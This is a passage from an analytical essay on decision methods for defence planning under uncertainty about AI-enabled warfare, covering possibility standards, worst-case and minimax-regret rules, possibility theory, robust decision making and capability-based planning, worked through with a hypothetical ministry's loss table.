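Curry (2019), a climate scientist, explains that the philosopher Gregor Betz takes "possible" to mean consistent with the relevant background knowledge. Planners can show this for some scenarios, such as a drone finishing its attack after losing its radio link, which Ukrainian crews see regularly. For other scenarios, planners can say only that they know of nothing that rules them out. For example, nobody has shown whether an AI system could track every missile submarine at sea.

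If the ministry accepts only what someone has shown to be possible, it will prepare only for weapons that already exist. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) says we commit the *verificationist fallacy* when we conclude that anything outside the demonstrated range is impossible. His example is the 2001 report of the UN's climate panel, which based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on models that left out the melting of polar ice sheets. But if the ministry accepts everything that nobody has ruled out, its list of possibilities will never end. In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009) recommends that scientists distinguish several kinds of possibility so that they don't have to choose between these two standards.

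Betz also warns against declaring an event impossible after refuting every known way it could happen. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, a safety group argued that no consistent theory allowed the collider to create stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz presumes the collider is safe, but points out that nobody could be sure of having considered every theory. Similarly, a ministry that has closed every known route into its radar network can't conclude that the network is secure.

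A simulation does not prove that something is possible either, because its assumptions may be false. The simulated aircraft kept attacking warships even without long-range missiles, but this is not evidence that a real commander would send them.

Philosophers have argued about this most carefully in climate science, where models also describe conditions that nobody has yet observed. *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* (Dethier, 2023) objects that treating a model's results as mere possibilities understates what scientists know. All models simplify, but astronomers who treat planets as points still calculate their velocities correctly, and climate models from as far back as the 1970s predicted the link between greenhouse gases and temperature well. Dethier argues that even if advice to governments should be less precise than the models, scientists should remove the precision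 only at the end, as they round a result only after finishing a calculation.

In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), Katzav replied that scientists usually can't tell what a model's successes and failures imply for an uncertain prediction, because the model is their main tool for working that out. This, not simplification, was his complaint. Around 2010, for example, climate models could reproduce a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as was thought, on the best estimates, to have caused past collapses. Nobody knew how much this flaw distorted the models' predictions for this century.

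Models of AI-enabled war fit Katzav's description better than climate models do. Dethier's best evidence is the decades of climate predictions that scientists have compared with outcomes, and no such record exists for wars between AI-equipped forces. But his objection applies to the parts of a war that the ministry can measure. If 40 of 100 test interceptors hit their targets, planners would lose useful information by recording only that an interceptor might hit.

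Katzav also thinks "not ruled out" is too loose a standard. A six-year-old can't rule out that a neighbour of the same age hacked into the family's Minecraft world while the computer was switched off, but that is because six-year-olds know little about hacking. Requiring consistency with everything we know would be too strict, because nobody can check a forecast against all of it. Katzav instead defines a scenario as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that roughly captures the circumstances, laws and mechanisms in its field.

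The ministry would therefore list an attack only once someone has explained roughly how it would come about. S3, in which drones and network attacks both succeed, qualifies. Guided drones have hit targets in Ukraine, and AI models have broken into simulated company networks, although nobody has seen the two combined on a large scale. The submarine tracker would stay on a separate list for research until someone can describe a sensor that could track submarines.

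### The worst-case rule

Once the ministry has listed the possible states, it can choose a programme without assigning them probabilities. The *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, is to choose the programme whose worst outcome is least bad. In the ministry's loss table, the largest loss is 100 points for A (advanced interceptors), 90 for B (cheap counter-drone systems) and 70 for C (dispersal and manual fallbacks), so the ministry would choose C under this rule. Planners using expected loss could drop C unless they thought S3 more likely than not.

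Under C, the loss will not exceed 70 in any listed state, but C does much worse than B in S1 and S2. Choosing C could be reasonable if the country could recover from a loss of 70 but not from one of 90. If it could recover from either, the ministry would be accepting much worse results in S1 and S2 to improve one outcome.

The rule uses only the worst loss in each row, so C's loss in S1 could rise from 45 to 69 without changing the choice. But adding a state can change it. Suppose an officer points out that sabotage teams could attack the dispersed sites, which have few guards. The planners add this state to the table and put the loss at 95 for C and 60 for each of the others. The worst losses are now 100 for A, 90 for B and 95 for C, so the ministry should buy B, even though nobody has asked how likely the sabotage is. Under this rule, the standard for calling something possible matters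 as much as any number in the table.

Planners who consider only a few extreme states may also miss the state in which an option does worst, a mistake that Betz calls *reduction to extremes*. For example, crews trained under C will notice if an attack shuts down the whole air-defence network, and will start working by hand. But if the attack only shifts some radar tracks by two kilometres, they may not notice, keep trusting their screens and suffer greater losses than in a full shutdown.

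### Degrees of possibility

The worst-case rule treats S3 as just as possible as S1, even if the evidence for S3 is much weaker. Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility theory in the 1970s, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it into a system that allows degrees of possibility. Each state gets a number from 0, for impossible, to 1, for fully possible. At least one state must have a 1, but several may, and the numbers need not add up to 1. The possibility of a group of states is the highest number in the group.

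Suppose the ministry gives S1 a possibility of 1, S2 0.8 and S3 0.4. Massed drone attacks work in both S2 and S3, so the possibility that they will work is 0.8, the larger of the two values. A second measure, *necessity*, is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite. The necessity of S1 is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. S1 is fully consistent with what the ministry knows, but that knowledge only weakly supports the conclusion that S1 must happen.

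Two forecasters can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. In an example from *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026), a statistician who has flipped a coin a hundred times and a pundit who knows nothing about two obscure teams may both give odds of 50:50. A possibilistic forecast can show the pundit's ignorance by rating every result of the match below 1, the value for full possibility. This departs from the rule that at least one state must have a 1, which Katzav describes as a condition of consistency. He notes that if no state on a list is fully possible, the truth may lie outside the list.

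Taking the highest number also prevents repetition from inflating an estimate. If ten think tanks describe the same drone attack, the method rates it no more possible than if only one had. This would have helped before the invasion of Ukraine, when a small group of analysts cited one another. But ten independent tests that agree would not raise the number either, so the method also discards real evidence.

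To choose between options, Dubois and Prade proposed a pessimistic rule that takes account of these degrees. The planners first turn each loss into a *utility* between 0 and 1, here 1 − loss/100, so that higher is better. They then take the larger of two numbers for each state, the utility and 1 minus the state's possibility. An option's score is the lowest result in its row:

score = minimum over states of max(1 − possibility, utility)

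In S3, for example, A has a utility of 0, but 1 minus the possibility is 0.6, so the result is 0.6. A barely possible state can't lower the score much, however bad it would be.

| Option | S1 (possibility 1) | S2 (possibility 0.8) | S3 (possibility 0.4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The ministry should buy B. If new evidence raises the possibility of S3 to 0.8, the scores become 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, so C is best. B has the highest score while the possibility of S3 is below 0.5, and C has the highest score once it is above 0.7. B and C are tied between those values. If every state has a possibility of 1, the rule becomes the ordinary worst-case rule.

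The problem is that the rule compares a degree of possibility with a degree of utility as though the two were on the same scale. Suppose the planners decide that the worst imaginable loss is 200 points instead of 100, and calculate utility as 1 − loss/200. The losses and possibilities are unchanged, but with the possibility of S3 at 0.4, the scores become 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.65 for C, so the ministry should now buy C instead of B. A ranking by expected loss would not have changed.

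Planners can avoid this by reading each possibility as an upper limit on a probability, as *Possibilistic forecast verification* effectively does. S3 would then have a probability of at most 40 per cent, and S2 and S3 together at most 80. Within those limits, the worst expected loss is 66 for A, 51 for B and 57 for C, so B is best on either scale. But the ministry would then be using a range of probabilities, which is the method it already had. Roussos (2022) made a general form of this objection in a *Philosophy of Science Higher Seminar* at Stockholm University, arguing that no concept of possibility can fit the evidence from climate models, come in degrees and support decisions without amounting to probability.

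Katzav rejects the upper-limit reading. One study of sea levels that used it rated rises of more than 0.98 metres by 2100 as less than fully possible, but gave them a probability of up to 34 per cent. He argues that nobody should ignore a 34 per cent chance, so it makes no sense to call such rises only partly possible. He would keep partial possibility for scenarios with a doubtful basis. That meaning is clear, but it doesn't help a ministry decide whether to rate S3 at 0.4 or 0.8, and the purchase depends on the rating. Sorting scenarios into impossible, not ruled out and shown to be possible is easier to defend than grading them to one decimal place.

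### Preparing for the worst in practice

In a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, American policymakers had to respond to an imagined smallpox attack. Montgomery and Nelson report that the exercise revealed gaps in their understanding of biological weapons and a shortage of possible responses. Hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, and state and federal authorities clashed. The exercise also showed that the government would need civilians to take part in the response.

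None of these findings depended on how likely a smallpox attack was, and a shortage of hospital beds would matter just as much in a natural epidemic. The ministry could likewise rehearse the night its radars fail. It might discover that only two people at each site can plot aircraft by hand, which it could correct within months at little cost.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that the United States should prepare now for crises that AI could produce. As evidence, they cite how often events have overturned presidents' plans. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that officials could foresee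 many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the hardest situations these could lead to.

These examples show that surprises occur, but not how often governments prepare for a worst case that never happens. Chorev and Predd say that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, and that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they expect much from it or little. Despite its title, their article does not claim that the worst is likely. Their advice is convincing for contingency plans and exercises, which mainly take staff time. It is less convincing as an argument for C, which would leave the country 20 to 30 points worse off than B unless S3 occurs.

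### When the worst case takes over

The journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) named the American policy of treating a 1 per cent chance that a threat was real as a certainty. Montgomery and Nelson blame the doctrine for hypervigilance about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and call it a tragic example of possibilistic thinking taken to its extreme. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and did not find the stockpiles it expected.

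In the ministry's case, suppose S1 has a probability of 79 per cent, S2 20 per cent and S3 1 per cent. The expected loss is about 21 for A, 25 for B and 46 for C. Under the doctrine, the ministry would treat S3 as certain and buy C, which has more than twice the expected loss of A.

Clarke could reply that possibilistic thinking was never meant to ignore likelihood. The doctrine was also one-sided. Anyone who considers the worst case for doing nothing should also consider the worst case for acting. There was surely at least a 1 per cent chance that an invasion would lead to years of fighting, and under the doctrine officials would have had to treat that as certain too.

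Another danger is that planners focus on one frightening scenario and neglect the others. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding, in a 1989 article, that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. A surprise attack would have been the hardest to survive, so analysts had some reason to study it more than its likelihood justified. But a general who read ten scenarios, nine of them about surprise attacks, might easily conclude that such an attack was probable. Betz describes the same error in a study that used how often a result appeared across 162 energy scenarios as a sign of how likely it was.

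Preparing for the worst case can also create a new danger. Montgomery and Nelson report Kanwisher's argument that planning for surprise attack encouraged governments to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental or malicious use more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, since nobody knows the real ones, suppose a high alert halves the yearly chance of a successful surprise attack, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, but raises the chance of an accidental launch from 0.05 to 0.25 per cent. The total danger rises from 0.25 to 0.35 per cent. Similarly, if the ministry let its air defences fire automatically to avoid being overwhelmed, they might shoot down an airliner. Planners should therefore list the accidents that each preparation could cause alongside the attacks it is meant to stop.

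Vivid stories cause a different kind of error. People tend to find a detailed scenario more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Fear makes this worse, because people frightened by an outcome often stop asking how probable it is.

Fiction has influenced American presidents. According to Montgomery and Nelson, Ronald Reagan asked about the security of the country's nuclear command system after seeing the film *WarGames*, and Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. Reagan's question was sensible, so a film can prompt useful work even if its story is unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson recommend openly acknowledging ideas that come from fiction and studying commonplace scenarios as well as exotic ones.

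Planners who refuse to estimate probabilities may still use them without saying so. Staff can invent far more scenarios than a minister can read, and when they choose five for a briefing, they will probably leave out those that seem far-fetched. Betz describes a German case from 2015 in which the choice suited the person making it. Auditors estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, depending on the scenario. The energy companies had set aside 38.3 billion, and the minister for economic affairs concluded that this was enough.

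In possibilistic planning, leaving out a far-fetched scenario takes only a rough judgement, which is easier to make than an estimate of 7 per cent. But other people can't challenge that judgement if they never see it. The ministry's staff could attach to each briefing a list of the scenarios they rejected, with a sentence explaining each rejection.

### Checking a rule for realistic scenarios

Montgomery and Nelson offer a rule for deciding which scenarios are too far-fetched. They argue that a futurist should make a minimal rewrite of the future and avoid heroic assumptions about technology. They adapted the rule from Clarke's advice that someone imagining an alternative past should make a "minimal rewrite of history". In November 2020, they wrote that AI predictions would break the rule if, for example, they depended on violations of Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors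 on a chip), early breakthroughs in large-scale quantum computing, a "singularity" arriving soon, or machine-learning methods or datasets that did not exist or would be impossible to gather.

The rule's second part limits scenarios to what real organisations can do. Montgomery and Nelson considered it unrealistic to assume that any country would adopt AI perfectly and completely, and wanted planners to allow time for buying and testing it. This part has held up well. AI-enhanced drones were still a tiny share of Ukraine's drone production in 2024, even though the war gave the country strong reasons to adopt them quickly. The warning about quantum computing also looks sound, since the technology has played no visible part in wars since 2020.

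The restriction on new machine-learning methods has done much worse. Suppose a futurist had predicted in November 2020 that within six years a language model would be part of the software American planners used in an air campaign against Iran, and that another would break into a simulated company network by itself. GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier, could do neither, and developers had not yet worked out many of the training methods that later models needed. Both predictions came true, but anyone applying the rule strictly would have rejected them.

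A more generous reader might have kept them. Language models had been improving as developers used more computing power, and a company can buy more chips without violating Moore's Law. On that reading, the minimal rewrite lets a rising trend continue. The rule, as Montgomery and Nelson state it, is compatible with either reading. They also want each scenario to contain a truly new idea, which is hard to do while changing as little as possible.

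Six years of unusually fast progress in one field are not enough to reject the rule. A more permissive version would have accepted predictions about quantum computers that did not come true. For software, though, the ministry should allow a scenario that needs a new method if the scenario extends an identifiable trend. It can be stricter about how quickly armies reorganise.

### Asking underwriters to price the stories

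*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes reintroducing explicit probabilities after the scenarios have been written. One group would write detailed stories of how advanced AI could cause great harm. Insurance underwriters, who decide what to charge for a risk, would then estimate how likely each story was and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers would combine the results. The groups would repeat the process to imagine and price events they had previously missed.

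An American terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. In 2024 it asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, scattering 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario specified the wind speed and the districts under the plume. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims.

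In its simplest form, the calculation that Carpenter and colleagues start from treats catastrophes as events that arrive at random but at a steady average rate, each with its own loss. The expected loss from a story is then

expected loss per year = average number of events per year × average loss per event

Suppose underwriters working for a ministry expect a strike on its only repair depot once in 40 years, with a loss of 30 points, and a successful attack on its whole radar network once in 200 years, with a loss of 100. The expected annual loss is 30/40, or 0.75 points, for the depot and 100/200, or 0.5 points, for the network. On these estimates, planners should protect the depot first, whereas ranking the scenarios by consequence alone would put the network first.

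Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, which is sensible because someone who has spent a month on a story is likely to find it convincing. They expect the process to limit excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because an implausible story would receive a low probability.

They support this with a mathematical model, and the terrorism programme is a weaker precedent than it seems. Its insurers could assume that the bomb had already exploded, so they only had to estimate the damage. Estimating how often such an attack will happen is harder, and the underwriters would have no more past cases to count than the ministry's own advisers. War is especially unfamiliar to them, because ordinary property policies usually exclude it. Betz calls it the *guru fallacy* to take probabilities from experts whose competence on the particular question nobody has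 established. The ministry should score the underwriters on short-range questions, as it would its own advisers, before relying on their prices.

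## Finding options that hold up across many futures

So far the ministry has compared three fixed programmes in three states. Planners can also improve the programmes by running each one through many possible futures, finding the conditions in which it fails, and changing it so that it fails in fewer of them. They are looking for a *robust option*, which does acceptably across a wide range of states, even if another option would do better in most of them.

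### Choosing by regret

An option's *regret* in a state is how much worse it does than the best option for that state. In S1, where AI changes little, programme A (advanced interceptors) does best, losing 10 points. B (cheap counter-drone systems) loses 25, so its regret is 15. C (dispersal and manual fallbacks) loses 45, so its regret is 35.

| Option | Regret in S1 | Regret in S2 | Regret in S3 | Largest regret |
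|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 35 | 30 | 0 | 35 |

Under the *minimax regret* rule, the ministry buys the programme whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. It will then be at most 20 points worse off than if it had known the state in advance.

The ministry has now reached three different answers from one loss table.

| Rule | Purchase | What the ministry avoids | What it accepts |
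|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, at 70, 20 and 10 per cent | A | Paying more than the threat is worth on average | A loss of 60 or 100 if the drones work |
| Worst case | C | Any loss above 70 | 35 points more than A if AI changes little |
| Minimax regret | B | Falling more than 20 points behind the best choice | A loss of 90 in S3 |

Ministers who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about the purchase, because they want to avoid different mistakes. Expected loss suits a ministry that trusts its probabilities and can absorb an occasional disaster. The worst-case rule suits a country that could not recover from a loss of 90. Minimax regret suits a government that cannot defend any probabilities but does not want to prepare only for the worst state. Minimax regret offers no protection if every option is bad. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National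 Security Policy Process*, notes that an option can have zero regret and still produce a result nobody would accept.

Regret also has a flaw that the other two rules lack. Adding an option the ministry would never buy can change the ranking of the rest. Suppose an official proposes D, which would move the whole air force into underground hangars. D is ruinously expensive and loses 90 points in S1 and S2, but only 40 in S3. The smallest loss in S3 therefore falls from 70 to 40, and every other programme's regret there rises by 30.

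| Option | Regret in S1 | Regret in S2 | Regret in S3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 35 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 0 | 80 |

The ministry should now buy C instead of B, although nothing about B or C has changed and D comes last. A contractor who sold dispersal equipment could therefore help his case by proposing D. Only an option that is best in at least one state can have this effect, so planners should remove options that the country could not afford before they calculate regrets. They could also measure regret against a fixed standard, such as the best result that any programme of the same price could achieve in each state. Popper's main definition similarly compares a strategy with one designed for exactly the conditions in question. But someone then has to work out what that ideal programme would be.

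### Stress-testing a plan step by step

Three states are too few to show where a programme fails, yet military planners have often relied on only a few more. Loeb (2005) found that American planners predicted the demand for precision-guided weapons from a few specific scenarios and did not treat cost as an integral factor. Popper explains why a short official list tends to survive. All the armed services had to approve the Pentagon's planning scenarios, and once they had agreed, nobody wanted to reopen a dispute that might threaten a service's budget.

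*Robust decision making* (RDM), a method developed largely at RAND, replaces the short list with many futures. Each future is one complete set of assumptions, so it is a state described in more detail. Analysts run their models over hundreds to thousands of these sets (Leftwich, Knopman et al., *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, 2019).

They begin by framing the decision, which means sorting everything relevant into four lists. For the ministry, these might be:

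- uncertainties outside its control, such as the number of drones in a raid;
- choices it can make, such as how many interceptors to buy;
- relationships between the two, such as whether losses follow the square law or the linear law;
- measures of success, such as how long the airfields stay open.

Popper points out that one agency may be able to decide something that another must treat as uncertain. The air-defence staff cannot control how quickly allies send more interceptors, but the foreign ministry may be able to negotiate the delivery schedule.

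Next, the analysts simulate. Suppose they want to know whether a stock of 3,000 cheap interceptors would last. They try 100, 200, 300 and 400 drones per raid, and hit rates of 15, 25, 35 and 45 per cent, which cover the range the planners expected after their test firings. They also try two, four and six raids, a month apart, before help arrives. That makes 4 × 4 × 3, or 48, futures. In each one,

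interceptors needed = number of raids × drones per raid ÷ hit rate

If 25 per cent of interceptors hit their targets, stopping four raids of 200 drones each would require 3,200 interceptors, so the stock would run out. It runs out in 24 of the 48 futures.

Real studies have too many uncertain inputs to test every combination. Twenty inputs with four values each would give about a trillion futures. Popper explains that analysts often use a *Latin hypercube* sample instead, which spreads the chosen cases evenly across the range of every input.

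The third step is to look for what the failures have in common. In a large study, analysts do this by *scenario discovery*, using an algorithm to find a few simple conditions that most of the failures meet, but here they can do it by hand. The stock runs out in 20 of the 24 futures with at least four raids of at least 200 drones, and in only four futures outside that group. A low hit rate predicts failure less well, because the stock runs out in only 16 of the 24 futures where the rate is 15 or 25 per cent. Within these ranges, the ministry should worry more about a long series of large raids than about the accuracy of its interceptors.

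The planners can now revise the option by cutting the initial stock to 2,500 and spending the savings on a standby contract with a factory, which will deliver 1,000 interceptors between one raid and the next. The revised plan fails in 9 futures instead of 24. In 7 of those 9, the hit rate is 15 per cent, so accuracy has become the main weakness, and more test firings might be worth the money. The planners can repeat the steps with whatever they learn.

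The revision has two drawbacks. If each raid brings 400 drones and the hit rate is 15 per cent, its smaller stock runs out during the first raid, whereas the original would have lasted into the second. The ministry would also have to pay to keep a production line ready in peacetime. In the last step, analysts present such trade-offs to decision-makers. Leftwich and colleagues say the main product should be a set of curves comparing the options rather than a single answer.

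Popper compares four options in an example adapted from a study of Israel's natural gas supply. A chart plots each option's regret against the odds of a stressful scenario, from 100 to 1 against it to 100 to 1 in favour. One option does well if the scenario is unlikely and another if it is likely. A third is second best across most of the range, and analysts who looked only for the best option would probably have rejected it. But it never does very badly, which makes it attractive to leaders who cannot agree on the odds.

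The ministry can treat its own programmes in the same way. If S2 is twice as likely as S3, A has the lower expected loss when the probability of S1 is above two-thirds, and B has the lower one otherwise. However likely S1 is, B's expected loss is at most 15 points higher than A's, while A's can be up to 30 points higher than B's. The ministry uses probabilities only at this stage.

Many defence questions have no computer model to run. Popper suggests asking experts to write down what they think causes what, and treating those statements as the model. He responds to the objection that such a model would be improvised and possibly worthless by saying that officials already argue from models of this kind but keep them in their heads. This is a good reason to write them down, since other people can then find the mistakes, though the statements may still be wrong.

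Participants at a workshop for the US Air Force told Leftwich and colleagues that suitable models might not exist and that the service might lack the necessary staff. The researchers recommended starting with a mostly qualitative analysis of one investment decision. This analysis would suit technologies such as AI and should take 8 to 12 months.

### Twenty years of munitions

RAND tried the full method on a purchase much like the ministry's. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) asked what mix of air-launched weapons the United States should hold. They used a program that generated twenty-year series of military campaigns and contained a fast model for allocating weapons to targets. They tested alternative strategies against many thousands of these series.

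Lempert and colleagues report that one of the strategies held up over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing the weapons used in each campaign. They examined a strategy labelled "Big+Deter-Mixed" in a moderate scenario and an extreme one. They proposed that later work look at purchase rules as well as the target for each type of weapon.

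A study of a single war would probably have missed the importance of replacing weapons, because replacement hardly matters until a second war begins. Suppose two countries each hold 1,000 long-range missiles and fire 800 in their first war. One then orders 200 a year and the other 50. Four years later, the first has 1,000 missiles again and the second has 400, even though a table of their original stocks would have shown them as equally prepared.

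American munitions stocks have recently shrunk in a similar way. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* cites Pentagon officials who say the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have used up about half the stock of some offensive weapons, including Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missiles. A longer-range version of that missile was among the most important inputs in the CSIS war games about Taiwan. Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* adds that the war with Iran also severely depleted air-defence interceptors, and that efforts to rebuild the stocks will take years to have an effect.

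These shortages show that the RAND team asked an important question, but not that its preferred strategy would have left the United States better supplied. The team called its work a proof of concept, and Popper wrote six years later that American national security agencies still had no complete example of a decision process built on these methods. Nobody can yet compare forces planned this way with those planned in the usual way.

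### Flexible, adaptive and robust

Searching a model's whole range of assumptions for the places where a plan succeeds or fails is known more broadly as *exploratory analysis*. RAND's Paul Davis describes it as a way of examining a "possibility space", in which each uncertain factor is one dimension and each point is a future. Analysts start with a broad view, often using simple models because they run quickly, and look for regions of special danger or opportunity. They then choose a small set of test scenarios to represent the whole range.

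Davis compares two strategies that both succeed in the standard case, which planners consider normal. When analysts vary two uncertain factors, one strategy soon starts to fail, while the other still has a chance of success across many more combinations of those factors. A planner who examined only the standard case would see no reason to prefer the second strategy.

The same is true in the model of two drone fleets in combat. In the standard case, AI makes Blue's drones one and a half times as effective, and Blue beats a Red fleet of 100 with either 100 or 125 drones. Across all the combinations of AI multiplier and Red fleet size, however, Blue wins in 40 per cent with 100 drones and 73 per cent with 125. The extra 25 drones only add cost in the standard case, but they help in futures where Red has built more drones or Blue's software performs worse than expected.

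Davis wants a strategy to provide three things:

- *flexibility* to take on different missions or objectives;
- *adaptiveness* to circumstances nobody anticipated;
- *robustness* to shocks.

"Robust" has a narrower meaning here than in RDM, where it often covers flexibility and adaptiveness too. For the ministry, flexible guns could also protect an army on the move, and adaptive launchers would accept a new type of interceptor. A robust airfield would have repair crews and spare fuel so that it could reopen after a successful raid.

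Davis also thinks it is not enough for an analyst to list the main assumptions, wait for the minister to acknowledge them, and present the results, even if the minister finds every assumption reasonable. Many officials would consider this good practice, but he thinks the analyst should also check that leaving something out because it is uncertain does not change the conclusion, and should suggest affordable ways to hedge. He considers such hedging more valuable than the last small improvements to a plan for the expected case.

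### Planning by capability

*Capability-based planning* begins with what a government or its forces must be able to do in many scenarios, without first deciding which scenario is most likely. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) examines how many field vehicles an army would need in 2025. It turns each scenario into a list of transport tasks, each with a start time, duration and permitted delay. It uses a program to search for cheap fleets that can complete every task in a scenario, then tests each fleet on the tasks from all the other scenarios.

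They advised against judging a fleet by its average result, because each result represents a future that could happen, whereas the variation averaged out in an engineering test is noise. They also rejected planning for the worst result, because the army would then buy too many vehicles. To keep fleets adaptable, their program favoured similar numbers of each vehicle type, a shortcut they admitted was inaccurate.

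In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to government responses to severe AI crises. They argue that ranking threats by likelihood has misled governments before. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

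The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. It described each with three yes-or-no questions, which give eight combinations of answers. For cyber attacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. When several published scenarios fitted a combination, the team took the most severe one. It had 28 scenarios in the end. This method should prevent the imbalance of an older American list, in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

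The researchers also listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, they asked three yes-or-no questions about each capability: whether it would help to meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated, from 1 to 3, how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might do to others.

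By August 2026, they had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They compared the ratings under five rules that a government might adopt. One rule, which they call "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective and does not cause the highest level of harm. Unlike regret in the sense used above, this rule involves no comparison with the best alternative. Other rules count only capabilities with no substitute, or only the most severe scenarios.

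Coordination seems to help in many scenarios but is rarely decisive. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed system.

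All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 had no substitute, so the whole response could fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be only 28 per cent.

Mengesha and colleagues hope that if most rules give the same ranking, a government can act before its members agree on how much risk to accept. Their practical suggestions fit this hope, since naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis costs little. But the agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five use the same ratings and four require the same minimum effectiveness. The remaining rule has a stricter requirement, and it is the only one that gave a different ranking.

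The research team makes only modest claims for its ranking. It assigned the ratings without a panel of outside experts, and the ratings for actions no government has ever taken are informed guesses. The method also identifies what governments would need but not what they already have, and it cannot determine how to divide a budget between capabilities. A defence ministry could still use the grid. Runway repair, for example, would help after a missile strike in S1 and after drone attacks in S2 and S3, so the ministry can start on it while people still disagree about the probabilities.

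### Objections and replies

The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the planners chose, as it did in the map of the drone battle. Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have chosen different scenarios, but argue that an explicit list at least shows where the bias lies. They are right that critics can add to a written list and repeat the analysis. But a ministry that has already chosen its supplier could still pick futures that favor the purchase.

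A related objection is that counting futures gives them all the same weight. The revised plan works in 81 per cent of the 48 futures, but that figure is not a probability, and neither is the share of wargames won. Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios on the list acts as the weighting, and that adding weights brings back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid. Popper answers that analysts should use the simulations to find the conditions that change the choice, and leave leaders to judge how credible those conditions are. That works if the briefing reports the conditions and leaves out the percentage. Even then, the conditions themselves depend partly on counting, because the analysts chose "four raids of 200 drones" by the number of failures it covered in their sample.

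Simulation cannot reveal a danger that the model leaves out. The interceptor model, for example, omits sabotage and the possibility that an enemy learns of the standby contract and bombs the factory. Abbass and colleagues note that planners also shape the futures they are preparing for. A country that buys the means to strike first may provoke the threat it wanted to prevent. The ministry should therefore draw up some futures separately for each option, just as it should estimate probabilities separately.

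Davis accepts that major surprises will occur anyway, so he wants general capabilities and organisations that can react quickly. Repair crews and spare parts are useful after many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has imagined. Nobody can test in advance how useful they would be, so this reply justifies some spending on general preparation, but the ministry cannot use it to decide how much.

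Choosing the more robust option can also raise the expected loss. At probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, choosing B over A adds only 1.5 points and leaves the ministry better off if the drones work. Davis recommends this kind of hedge. But minimax regret would still favour B if S1 were 99 per cent likely and the other two states shared the remaining 1 per cent. B's expected loss would then be about 25 and A's about 11, so the ministry would be accepting 14 more points of expected loss to guard against something very unlikely. A minister who finds both S2 and S3 barely credible should buy A. The regret table doesn't include probabilities, so the analysts should also show him how the choice changes with the odds.

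## Setting triggers and revising the plan

The probability estimates behind this year's purchase may look wrong in three years. By then, engineers will have fired more test interceptors, other countries may have fought with guided drones, and AI systems will have improved. The ministry can write a plan that it expects to revise as evidence arrives. But it first has to decide whether to order now or wait for that evidence, which depends on how much the evidence is worth.

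### What learning is worth

At probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, programme A (advanced interceptors) has the lowest expected loss, 29 points. Suppose the ministry could learn the true state before ordering. It would buy A in S1 and lose 10, B (cheap counter-drone systems) in S2 and lose 20, and C (dispersal and manual fallbacks) in S3 and lose 70. Its expected loss would be

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 18

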